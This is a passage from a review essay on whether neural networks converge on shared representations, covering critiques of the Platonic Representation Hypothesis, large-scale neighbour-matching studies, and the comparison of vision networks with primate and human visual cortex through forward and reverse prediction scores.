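Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after correction, which suggests that the networks place the same items near each other but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on these local neighbourhoods.

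Shi and colleagues object that the correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which needn't be the layers where the two networks agree best. For example, if a pair of small networks scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a pair of larger networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55, the corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger pair looks less alike. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though that family had only three sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that convergence on overall distances remains an open question.

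The neighbour trend isn't fully secure either, because it can depend heavily on clipping extreme activity values. Huh and colleagues clipped these values before measuring anything. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between model size and the nearest-neighbour score went from 0.84 to −0.92.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

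A set of 1,024 items is sparse. If it contains only one other car, that car may be the nearest neighbour of any car in both the images and the captions, simply because nothing closer is available. In a much larger set, a vision network might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke, Efros and colleagues tested whether agreement survives in such sets in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items, after removing near-duplicates. These are the results for DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family:

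| Items searched | k | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

With k = 10, the score falls by about 94%, but its ratio to chance rises from about 14 to about 12,000. Koepke and colleagues reply that this ratio is the wrong measure, because identical representations would share their neighbours in a set of any size. That seems right as an argument against full convergence. But the ratio also means that the two networks still have something in common at this scale, even if it determines very few of the ten nearest neighbours. Some of the surviving matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

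Scores remained much higher for pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. One pair was two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, so their agreement is unsurprising. The agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder is more informative because they were trained with different objectives.

The score between images and text is also stable if k grows with the dataset. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items, and 1% of 15 million is 150,000. With sets of 150,000 neighbours, the agreement is about as good as before, and the chance level stays at 0.01. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

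Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. As a set grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. In their measurements on sets of 256 to 16,384 images, each doubling cut the typical score by about 33% for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision networks and 1% for language models that differed only in their random initialisation. Chance scores halve with each doubling. The change of scale helps explain why the score falls but doesn't restore the stronger claim, because vision and language networks still disagree on fine distinctions more than two vision networks do.

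Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models scored better without becoming more similar to DINOv2. The only vision networks in this check were DINOv2 networks of various sizes, so better vision networks might still give a different result.

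Short captions may also reduce agreement between vision and language networks, since a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that length, agreement between vision and language networks was 83–92% of the level between vision networks when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA. Koepke and colleagues attribute the difference to CKA's emphasis on the few directions in which activity varies most. Restricting both representations to their three strongest directions gave an RSA score of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55.

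The division between shared categories and unshared details is not strict, however. Within single ImageNet classes, where the photographs differ only in details, RSA between vision and language networks reached 77–85% of the vision–vision level, a higher percentage than for all the photographs together.

### Matching without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same items in the same way, we should be able to match the items in one to those in the other using only the distances between items within each network. This is a demanding test, and chance similarity can't easily explain a success.

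Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether images and words could be matched without paired examples, using 33 vision and 27 language models. For each category, such as "cat", they averaged a vision network's activity over many photographs and a language model's activity over several descriptions. They then searched for the assignment of words to image categories that made the distances between categories in the two networks agree best. Ten categories allow 3.6 million assignments, so they developed an approximate search method. For many sets of categories, the method found matches well above chance, and these were good enough to build a simple image classifier without any labelled images.

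Some sets of categories gave poor matches, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to select sets that were likely to work. Averaging also removes the differences between individual photographs, where Koepke and colleagues found much of the disagreement. Learning may not account for all of the correspondence, because Schnaus and colleagues note that scrambling the correct pairs lowers the similarity between the two tables even for networks with random weights.

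Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that some language models produce to summarise individual passages of text for search and sorting. They trained a translator called vec2vec on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. The training rewarded translations that a separate network couldn't distinguish from the second model's real embeddings. It penalised translations that changed the distances between passages or that didn't return to their starting point when translated back.

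On new passages from the same source, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to vec2vec's output in 82–100% of cases. Three of the models were built on an earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings matched one another almost perfectly without translation, so translation had little to add. Between other pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched. Translating from the model GTR to the model Granite, for instance, raised the success rate from 0% to 99%.

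Performance was usually still good on tweets but often very poor on hospital records, where it was 8% from Granite to the model GTE and 1% from GTR to the model E5. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result. They state their conjecture only for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. The result is therefore strong evidence that text models share a detailed arrangement of everyday text, but it isn't evidence that text and images lead to the same arrangement.

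### Networks that model matter

Networks trained on photographs and text may agree partly because they copy from people, but this is less of a concern for networks trained on atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven independently trained networks that predict how atoms interact. Each network had its own internal coordinates, so the researchers used common reference points, or anchors, to place all seven in one space. The same organisation of the chemical elements, following the periodic table, appeared there despite differences in the networks' design and training data.

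The networks are unlikely to have learned that pattern from human descriptions of the elements, so it is better evidence of convergence than a match between captions and photographs. But all seven networks do much the same job, and any good predictor of atomic behaviour would have to capture the regularities reflected in the periodic table. The result fits the view that a shared task narrows the range of solutions. It is weaker evidence on whether networks with different tasks converge, and because the comparison uses common anchors, it is a weaker test than matching without paired examples.

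### How the authors of the hypothesis have responded

Huh and colleagues published their work as a position paper, a format for arguing a view, and listed several of these limits themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), senior author Phillip Isola acknowledges that the question is far from settled and that no single paper can settle it, since researchers could always test another set of pictures or sentences. He finds the cases where networks converge more compelling than those where they may not, saying that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals."

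Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four authors and later worked on *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that the differences reveal more. He also pointed out that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what people see and read. Isola's preference is reasonable for someone looking for a general law, but it is a risky way to test one, because with enough datasets and measures some will show agreement. The two sides seem to be on good terms. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly, and Maria Brbić, who worked with Gröger, calls the original authors' response "very constructive" in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

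Brian Cheung, who co-wrote the original paper, has since studied which images produce agreement. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four vision networks until they matched as closely as possible, then measured how far each network placed each image from that image's average position across the networks. Vision and language models agreed up to twice as well on images where the vision networks agreed with each other. The disagreement among three of the networks also partly predicted how far the fourth would deviate, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.43.

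Some images produce more agreement than others across several kinds of network, though it isn't yet clear what those images have in common. This supports Efros's worry about datasets, since a researcher could nearly double a convergence score just by choosing different images.

### What agreement between networks implies about brains

Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from their hypothesis that if better networks approach a representation that brains share, the factors that make networks more alike should also make them more like brains. Testing this requires brain recordings. Hosseini and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from their own earlier work, in which agreement among networks went together with better prediction of brain activity.

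Without such recordings, agreement among networks is weak evidence about brains, because any of several features that networks share and brains lack could explain it. Most of the networks compared here learned by small corrections to all their weights at once, many have the same basic architecture, and the vision networks were trained on still photographs instead of a continuous scene they could move through.

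Disagreement among networks doesn't tell us much about brains either. If the distance tables of two networks have a correlation of ρ, simple algebra shows that a brain's table could still have a correlation with both of them as high as

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Vision and language networks have an RSA score of 0.55 with each other on ImageNet, so both could score as high as 0.88 with the same brain. They could therefore both match the brain closely while matching each other only moderately. Two networks with identical RSA tables could also both have a correlation of zero with the brain's table.

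The same measurement problems affect comparisons between networks and brains. Gröger and colleagues list work behind Brain-Score among the studies that search many layers and report the best one, so chance can inflate those scores too. The limited number of images is harder to fix. Experimenters cannot show a monkey 15 million photographs, and with a thousand or so, a high nearest-neighbour score may only mean that the monkey's cortex and the network both separate animals from vehicles.

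## Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Much of the case for brain-like networks began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that the units of a network trained only to recognise objects could predict how neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys respond to images. They used neural recordings only after the network was trained, to fit the weighted sums that turn its activity into predictions.

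*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, which Yamins co-wrote, describes the network as a combination of several convolutional networks. In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch. An automated search chose the designs by how well they recognised objects.

The network even predicted IT neurons better than one trained directly on the neural responses, as Linsley, Feng and Serre recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). This suggested that the network resembled this part of the cortex because the demands of recognising objects had shaped both. Later work found that the layers of such networks match the order of the brain's visual areas, with early layers predicting V1 and later layers predicting V4 and IT, according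 to *STSBench*. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* left open whether the networks used mechanisms like the brain's, and concluded only that poor performance was no longer a reason to dismiss the idea.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues turned this kind of test into a public ranking called Brain-Score. Anyone can submit a network, and the tests use recordings that entrants can't see. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* describes the overall score as a combination of neural scores, for areas such as V1, V2, V4 and IT, and behavioural scores, which measure how closely a network's answers match people's. The ranking made it easy to check whether engineering progress was also producing better models of the brain.

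### One score, from image to number

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) used a version of the IT test with 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes in macaques. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes recordings of the same kind. The monkeys kept their gaze still while images appeared for 100 milliseconds each. Each image showed a computer-generated object, such as a car or a face, at a random size, position and angle against an unrelated background. The researchers averaged each electrode's response over 47 showings. Each electrode recorded several neurons at once, so the score applies to small clusters of cells.

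Gokce and Schrimpf ran the same 2,560 images through each network and recorded the activity of one layer for each brain area. They chose that layer using networks trained on a full dataset, and used the same layer in networks of the same design trained on less data. They fitted the regression to 2,304 of the images, then correlated its predictions for the other 256 with the real responses. They repeated this ten times with different splits of the images.

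The last step divides each electrode's raw correlation by its noise ceiling. If the noise variance on a single showing is ten times the variance that the images cause, averaging 47 showings gives an electrode a ceiling of 0.91, so a raw correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.66. The IT score summarises these corrected correlations across all the electrodes.

Gokce and Schrimpf used the same recordings to choose the layers and to score the networks, which could inflate the scores. They therefore compared their results with scores on Brain-Score's private data and found an almost perfect correlation. This supports their ranking of the networks, but the scores could still all be too high, because a bias that raised them equally wouldn't affect the correlation.

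### What happened as networks improved

For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, but Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship has reversed. They measured recognition on ImageNet, which requires networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. On Brain-Score, IT prediction improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy, when the best of them explained roughly half of the neural variance. Networks with higher accuracy than that predicted IT less well.

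Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library covering a decade of computer vision. On a version of ImageNet with more careful labels, 111 of the networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted IT activity no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

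Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that might explain the differences. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data were associated with better IT prediction. Among the more accurate ones, they found no such association for any factor they examined, including the number of layers, the number of weights and the variety of the training data. They suspect that the newer networks rely on features that primates don't use, such as background textures, and they support this with maps of the image regions that people find informative. The lack of association with design choices is weaker evidence, because it would also occur if the best networks differed too little for the recordings to distinguish them.

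Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the design, the size and the number of training images, from one per category to a full dataset, and fitted curves to the results:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The behavioural score compares a network's pattern of confusions between objects with that of primates. These are the values that the curves give:

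| Training computation (operations) | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²³ | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The neural score is nearly at its limit by the second row, while the behavioural score keeps rising slowly. It would take about 10³² operations for the behavioural score to reach 0.9, a trillion times as many as in the second row, so the prediction that behaviour will eventually match perfectly depends on a very long extrapolation.

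Gokce and Schrimpf's neural limit of 0.48 is a correlation, so it can't be compared directly with the "half of the variance" that Linsley and colleagues report. For a single electrode, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that the network explains only about 23% of the explainable variance.

More training images helped more than larger networks did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the computation, the best overall score would come from using about five times as many training images and twice as many weights. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained only on photographs of places scored below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. The digit result fits the contravariance principle, since telling ten digits apart is an easy task with many possible solutions. But digits also look nothing like the test images, so a network trained on them would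 have little chance to learn the relevant features even if its task were hard.

### Eight datasets and three ways to raise a score

A plateau in one set of monkey recordings might be peculiar to those recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) therefore repeats the analysis on eight datasets. Three contain electrode recordings from macaques, and the other five come from people: two from fMRI, two from electroencephalography (EEG) and one from magnetoencephalography (MEG). EEG and MEG record the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head, with precise timing but little detail about where the activity arises.

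Scores levelled off in all eight. Gokce and colleagues fitted their curves to the networks from the earlier study, then checked them against networks from TIMM, which showed the same pattern. Designs whose scores differed widely after a little training had similar scores after a lot more. Transformers, for instance, have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, because their units can combine information from distant parts of an image from the start. They scored badly with little training data but caught up when given more.

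Gokce and colleagues then tried training networks on brain recordings as well as photographs. This slightly raised scores on most datasets, including ones not used in the extra training. For one small transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The other four networks they tested also became slightly more like the brain and slightly less accurate. If better object recognition still made networks more like the brain, one might have expected the two to improve together.

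The largest gains came when Gokce and colleagues kept the networks the same and fitted the regression to more pairs of images and brain responses. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of pairs doubled. For four datasets, the fitted curves reach a perfect score when extrapolated. Although these are only extrapolations, they make it harder to treat any single score as the share of the brain's activity that networks can account for, because the score depends partly on how much data the experimenter has for fitting the regression.

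The score also depends on the recordings. With all the available data, ordinary linear regression gave an average score of 0.80 on a large set of macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT, 0.69 on one fMRI dataset and 0.25 on one EEG dataset. The correction for noise should in principle remove the effect of differences in recording quality, so this wide range suggests that other features of the data matter too. For example, Gokce and colleagues averaged the electrode recordings over time and used only still images.

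### Studies that found a rising trend

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared 594 vision networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at natural scenes, using CKA instead of regression. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.53. Accuracy on other image tests, including one made of sketches, correlated with brain similarity about as strongly. Shen and colleagues see this as convergent evolution, like the camera eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

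A correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in how similar networks are to the brain. Shen and colleagues also found that similarity rose more slowly with accuracy among the more accurate networks.

They then tracked networks through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance, but the order of events doesn't establish that. A network probably has to detect edges and textures before it can name objects, and the visual cortex detects them too, so similarity could rise early even if the network's representations later became less like the brain's.

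In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel and colleagues separately varied network size, length of training and type of image within a single family of networks, DINOv3. Like its predecessor DINOv2, DINOv3 learns from images without labels. This design can show what each factor contributes to brain similarity, which a survey of ready-made networks can't. It also avoids relying solely on ImageNet accuracy, which measures how well a network has learned one set of human labels.

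### Why the trends differ

The studies report a rise, a plateau and a decline, and all three can appear in the same data. For example, six networks might have ImageNet accuracies of 20, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 85%, and IT scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.48, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45. Accuracy and IT score have a correlation of 0.85 across all six, but among the three most accurate networks the score falls as accuracy rises. A study with many weak networks would therefore find a strong positive trend even if IT scores were falling among the most accurate ones.

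This may explain why a controlled study of DINOv3 found large effects of size and training, while Gokce and colleagues found that DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP all reach similar scores. Small or briefly trained versions of a network can still improve a lot, but scores have already levelled off for the finished networks that people normally download.

The range of networks can't be the whole explanation, because Linsley and colleagues found a decline in networks from TIMM and Gokce and colleagues found a plateau in a selection from the same library. One difference is that Linsley and colleagues drew the trend through the networks that predicted the brain best at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues fitted all the networks in their main set. The best scores can fall while the average stays level. They also depend more on chance. If a library contains many networks near 70% accuracy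 and few near 85%, the best score will tend to be higher in the larger group, even if both groups predict the brain equally well on average.

The brain data differ too. The decline appeared in recordings from monkey IT, whereas Gokce and colleagues averaged over several areas and datasets, and Shen and colleagues used human fMRI, which combines the activity of many neurons. A network could match individual IT sites less well and still match the broad pattern of activity across the cortex.

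Finally, regression can pick out a weak signal in a layer and amplify it, while CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can also rise with the width of a layer by chance alone. More accurate networks are often wider, so some of the rise that Shen and colleagues found might come from width, although using many images keeps this effect small.

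The studies agree that scores flatten. Even Shen and colleagues, who expected convergence, found diminishing returns. It is less clear whether scores then fall. Linsley and colleagues note that other controlled analyses have reached conclusions similar to theirs, but Gokce and colleagues found a plateau, so the answer may depend on the choice of networks, recordings and trend lines. But a plateau is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the convergence argument, which predicts that networks will keep getting closer to the brain as they improve.

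### Why very different networks score alike

By 2024, Conwell and colleagues had found that ready-made networks with very different designs predict activity in the visual cortex about equally well. One possible reason is that the networks share the features that matter most for the score. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions of activity that recur across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to human fMRI recordings. If so few dimensions account for most of the similarity, two networks can differ in hundreds of others and still get almost the same score.

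The flexibility of regression is another reason. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and ignores the background, while a network layer has two units that respond mostly to how bright the background is:

| Image | Neuron | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dark background | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, bright background | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Cup, dark background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup, bright background | 0 | 10 | 1 |

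Unit 1 has a correlation of only 0.10 with the neuron, and unit 2 has a correlation of zero. Yet unit 1 minus ten times unit 2 gives 1, 1, 0, 0, which is exactly the neuron's response. The formula would also work for new images of dogs and cups that follow the same pattern, so testing on unseen images wouldn't reveal the difference between the units and the neuron. RSA with straight-line distances would reveal it, because it gives −0.50. Trying to predict the units from the neuron would too, because the neuron accounts for only 1% of the variance in unit 1.

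The layer does contain information about dogs, and a weighted sum can extract it. But almost all of the network's activity reflects something the neuron doesn't respond to, and the score doesn't show this. A real layer allows far more combinations than two units do. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, one network supplied 4,096 units for 1,960 images. The linear regressions in the 2026 scaling study had 230 million weights on average. A method with about a tenth as many weights predicted brain activity slightly better, so many of the weights in the larger regressions were unnecessary for prediction.

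Gokce and Schrimpf found that two families of convolutional networks, ResNets and EfficientNets, predicted neural activity well even with their random starting weights. Part of a trained network's score may therefore come from its design and the regression rather than from training on the task. A fair estimate of what training adds would subtract the untrained version's score.

Even the comparison that made the 2014 result striking may not hold with more data. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that networks trained only on fMRI recordings rival the best task-trained networks at predicting several higher visual areas. With enough recordings, a network may not need to learn object recognition to predict these areas. Linsley and colleagues note that networks trained without labels also predict the visual cortex well, so object classification isn't the only task that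 leads networks to resemble it. These findings are compatible with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since all these networks have to represent the same visual world, but they weaken the case that object recognition in particular explains IT.

A review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, summarised in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), proposes testing rival models on images chosen to make their predictions disagree. Models that work quite differently can fit the data about equally well when the test images are ordinary photographs.

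### The debate over prediction and explanation

The question has become more pressing because of the money now going into prediction. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea that networks trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did with text. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes one such network, TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the whole brain from what a person sees, hears and reads. Serre and Pavlick asked whether such models will transform brain science in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025).

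In November 2026 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, an AI and neuroscience researcher. They disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and about whether an explanation has to include the body.

In an essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brunton argues that the body inescapably shapes what the brain does, and that it is misleading to treat the brain as only forming representations of the world without acting on it. The standard tests of vision treat the brain this way. The monkeys hold their gaze still, the images don't move, and the analysis often averages the responses over time. A network could get a perfect score on these tests without modelling how an animal moves its eyes to find out more. The paper on TRIBE v2 acknowledges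 a similar limit, that the model treats the brain as a passive observer.

Brunton suggests connecting detailed models of an animal's nervous system to a simulated body, now that maps of the fly's neural wiring have made this practical. But such models can mislead, as Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They attached the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, but they learned nothing about worms or flies from this, because the trained network could make up for a nervous system from the wrong animal. Regression can similarly hide a mismatch between a network and a cortex.

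In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), an essay written to accompany the debate, Mineault thinks networks are useful partly because they don't fully match the brain. If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis were exactly true of the brain, neuroscientists could wait for AI to improve. Mineault argues that it isn't, because networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and scores have barely changed in ten years. Mineault treats convergence as the default expectation, and "divergence between capable neural networks and brains becomes a central object of study."

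The figure of one half needs some care because scores depend heavily on the recordings and on the data available for regression. Mineault's broader point doesn't depend on that figure, since Gokce and colleagues found no dataset in which larger networks or more photographs kept closing the gap.

A network that predicts neural responses can help explain them. Linsley and colleagues describe networks trained to predict the responses of cells in the salamander's retina. By examining the units inside these networks, researchers worked out how the retina might produce some puzzling responses to motion, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. In studies of the visual cortex, however, researchers have mostly compared networks by their prediction scores, and Gokce and colleagues warn that a better score doesn't by itself establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism.

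## Which features brains and networks share

Because regression can give no weight to units that don't help it predict brain activity, a high forward score doesn't show what else a network contains. Several groups have therefore tried to identify which parts of their representations networks and brains share. One group found that much of a network's activity has no counterpart in the recorded neurons, while others found a core of features that almost every network shares with the visual cortex. These findings seem to conflict at first.

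### Predicting the network from the brain

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used neurons in macaque IT cortex to predict the units of a network, the reverse of the usual direction. The reverse score is the share of variance explained, averaged over all units. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in March 2026.

York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 1,320 main images of ten kinds of object, such as a bear, a face, a car and a chair, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised pictures. In an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar describe recordings from 288 sites in two macaques. The monkeys performed 45 tasks, telling apart the two objects in each possible pair of the ten. Eighty people gave answers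 for comparison.

The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, the scores were about the same in both directions. This control shows that the method doesn't always produce lopsided scores when it compares two systems.

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT activity predicts well "common" and the ones it predicts badly "unique". The common units also predict behaviour better. In the conference abstract, the tenth of units that IT predicted best gave better predictions of how well people and monkeys told the objects apart than the tenth it predicted worst. This held for four networks of quite different design. Part of this advantage is to be expected, because IT neurons carry a lot of information about which object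 is present. Any unit they predict well probably carries some of that information too, and the task requires it.

Kohitij Kar told York University that AI systems seem to solve visual tasks "partly using internal strategies that the brain may not use." The reverse score alone can't establish this, because a unit may vary from image to image without affecting the network's answer. Testing the claim would require disabling the unique units and checking whether the network still recognised the objects.

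The features that look most brain-like are not always the ones that networks share with brains. The human visual cortex has areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and networks contain units with similar preferences. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, researchers predicted these areas' responses without the matching units, and then with only those units. The matching units were not necessary, because a weighted sum of other units could predict the responses, and they were not sufficient on their own.

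Some changes that raise the forward score lower the reverse score. Dodaro (2026, *Neuroscience Seminars at York University*), reporting on a talk by Muzellec, lists larger networks and training on a single task among them, and says that training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks can avoid the trade-off. Adversarially trained networks have higher reverse scores, which Mineault takes as a sign that ordinary networks pick up many brittle features that brains don't use. The match also depends on what the monkey is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with IT while two monkeys either just watched the 1,320 images or discriminated the objects in them. The match was worse during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be better because the networks were trained on object recognition.

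### Whether a few hundred neurons are enough

The main weakness of reverse prediction is that experimenters record every unit of a network but only a tiny sample of IT. Suppose a network layer and IT represented images along the same 1,000 independent dimensions, with equal variance on each. A layer of 1,000 units could cover all 1,000 dimensions and predict every neuron perfectly. But 288 recording sites could cover at most 288 of them, so on average they could explain no more than 29% of the variance in the units, even though the two systems represented the same things.

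Equal prediction scores in both directions between monkeys don't rule this out. In this example, two monkeys with 144 recorded sites each would predict each other equally badly, at 14%. A high score between monkeys would be more reassuring, because it would mean that the recorded sites cover most of what IT neurons respond to. Real activity is also concentrated in far fewer dimensions than in the example, so a small sample captures more of it.

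Muzellec and Kar found that the reverse score depends partly on how many dimensions a network's features span. This fits both explanations, since the brain may lack the extra dimensions or the electrodes may have missed them.

### Training a network to match in both directions

In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that training can change the reverse score. They worked with SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of a photograph as the same picture. They didn't train it on brain data. Instead, they added a penalty that controls how quickly variance falls from a layer's strongest dimension to its weaker ones. If the variance of the i-th strongest dimension is proportional to

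i^(−α)

then a larger α concentrates activity in fewer dimensions. The tenth dimension has 32% of the variance of the first when α is 0.5, 10% when α is 1 and 3% when α is 1.5.

At the highest values of α, between 1.2 and 1.6, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. To combine the two directions, Kostousov and colleagues used a score that Muzellec and Kar had introduced, where F is the forward score and R the reverse score:

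combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

The combined score is lower than the average when the two scores differ. For example, scores of 50% and 10% average 30% but give a combined score of 17%. The new training raised the combined score from about 20% to 31%.

The network became considerably worse at predicting the brain, judging by figures from Kostousov and colleagues, who describe this loss of forward predictivity as modest. Their initial reverse score (how well the brain predicts the network) of 12% and combined score of 20% imply a forward score of roughly 60%. The later reverse score of 29% and combined score of 31% imply a forward score of about 33%.

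The reverse score may also have risen simply because a network that concentrates its variance in a few dimensions is easier to predict from any small set of signals, and the test used only 168 recording sites. Earlier work put α at about 1 in the visual cortex, but the combined score kept improving beyond that value, so the improvement didn't come just from matching the brain's α. Kostousov and colleagues tested one kind of network at one layer and present the work as a first demonstration.

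### A small set of shared dimensions

Chen and Bonner emphasise what networks and brains share. They found that networks reduced to fewer than ten dimensions each kept their similarity to human fMRI recordings. They broke each layer into principal components. The first component is the weighted combination of units that varies most across images, the second is the most variable combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They gave each component two scores. Its universality is how well other networks can predict it, and its brain similarity is how well fMRI activity from the visual cortex can predict it, averaged over eight people. The brain similarity score is a kind of reverse prediction that uses voxels instead of neurons.

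The researchers scored more than 200,000 components from networks that differed in random starting weights, design or task. Most components scored near zero on both measures, so this study also found that the brain does not predict most of a network's dimensions. But a minority scored high on both. Very few components were predictable from the brain but specific to one kind of network.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68 in trained networks. It fell to 0.29 to 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, so part of the relationship arises because strong signals are easier to predict. Untrained networks also shared components with one another, because they had received the same photographs, but brain responses predicted these components much less well.

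Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what the dimensions shared across vision networks represent. For each of 162 networks, they measured how similarly it represented 22,248 photographs and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions. People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on a dimension and judged what they had in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed.

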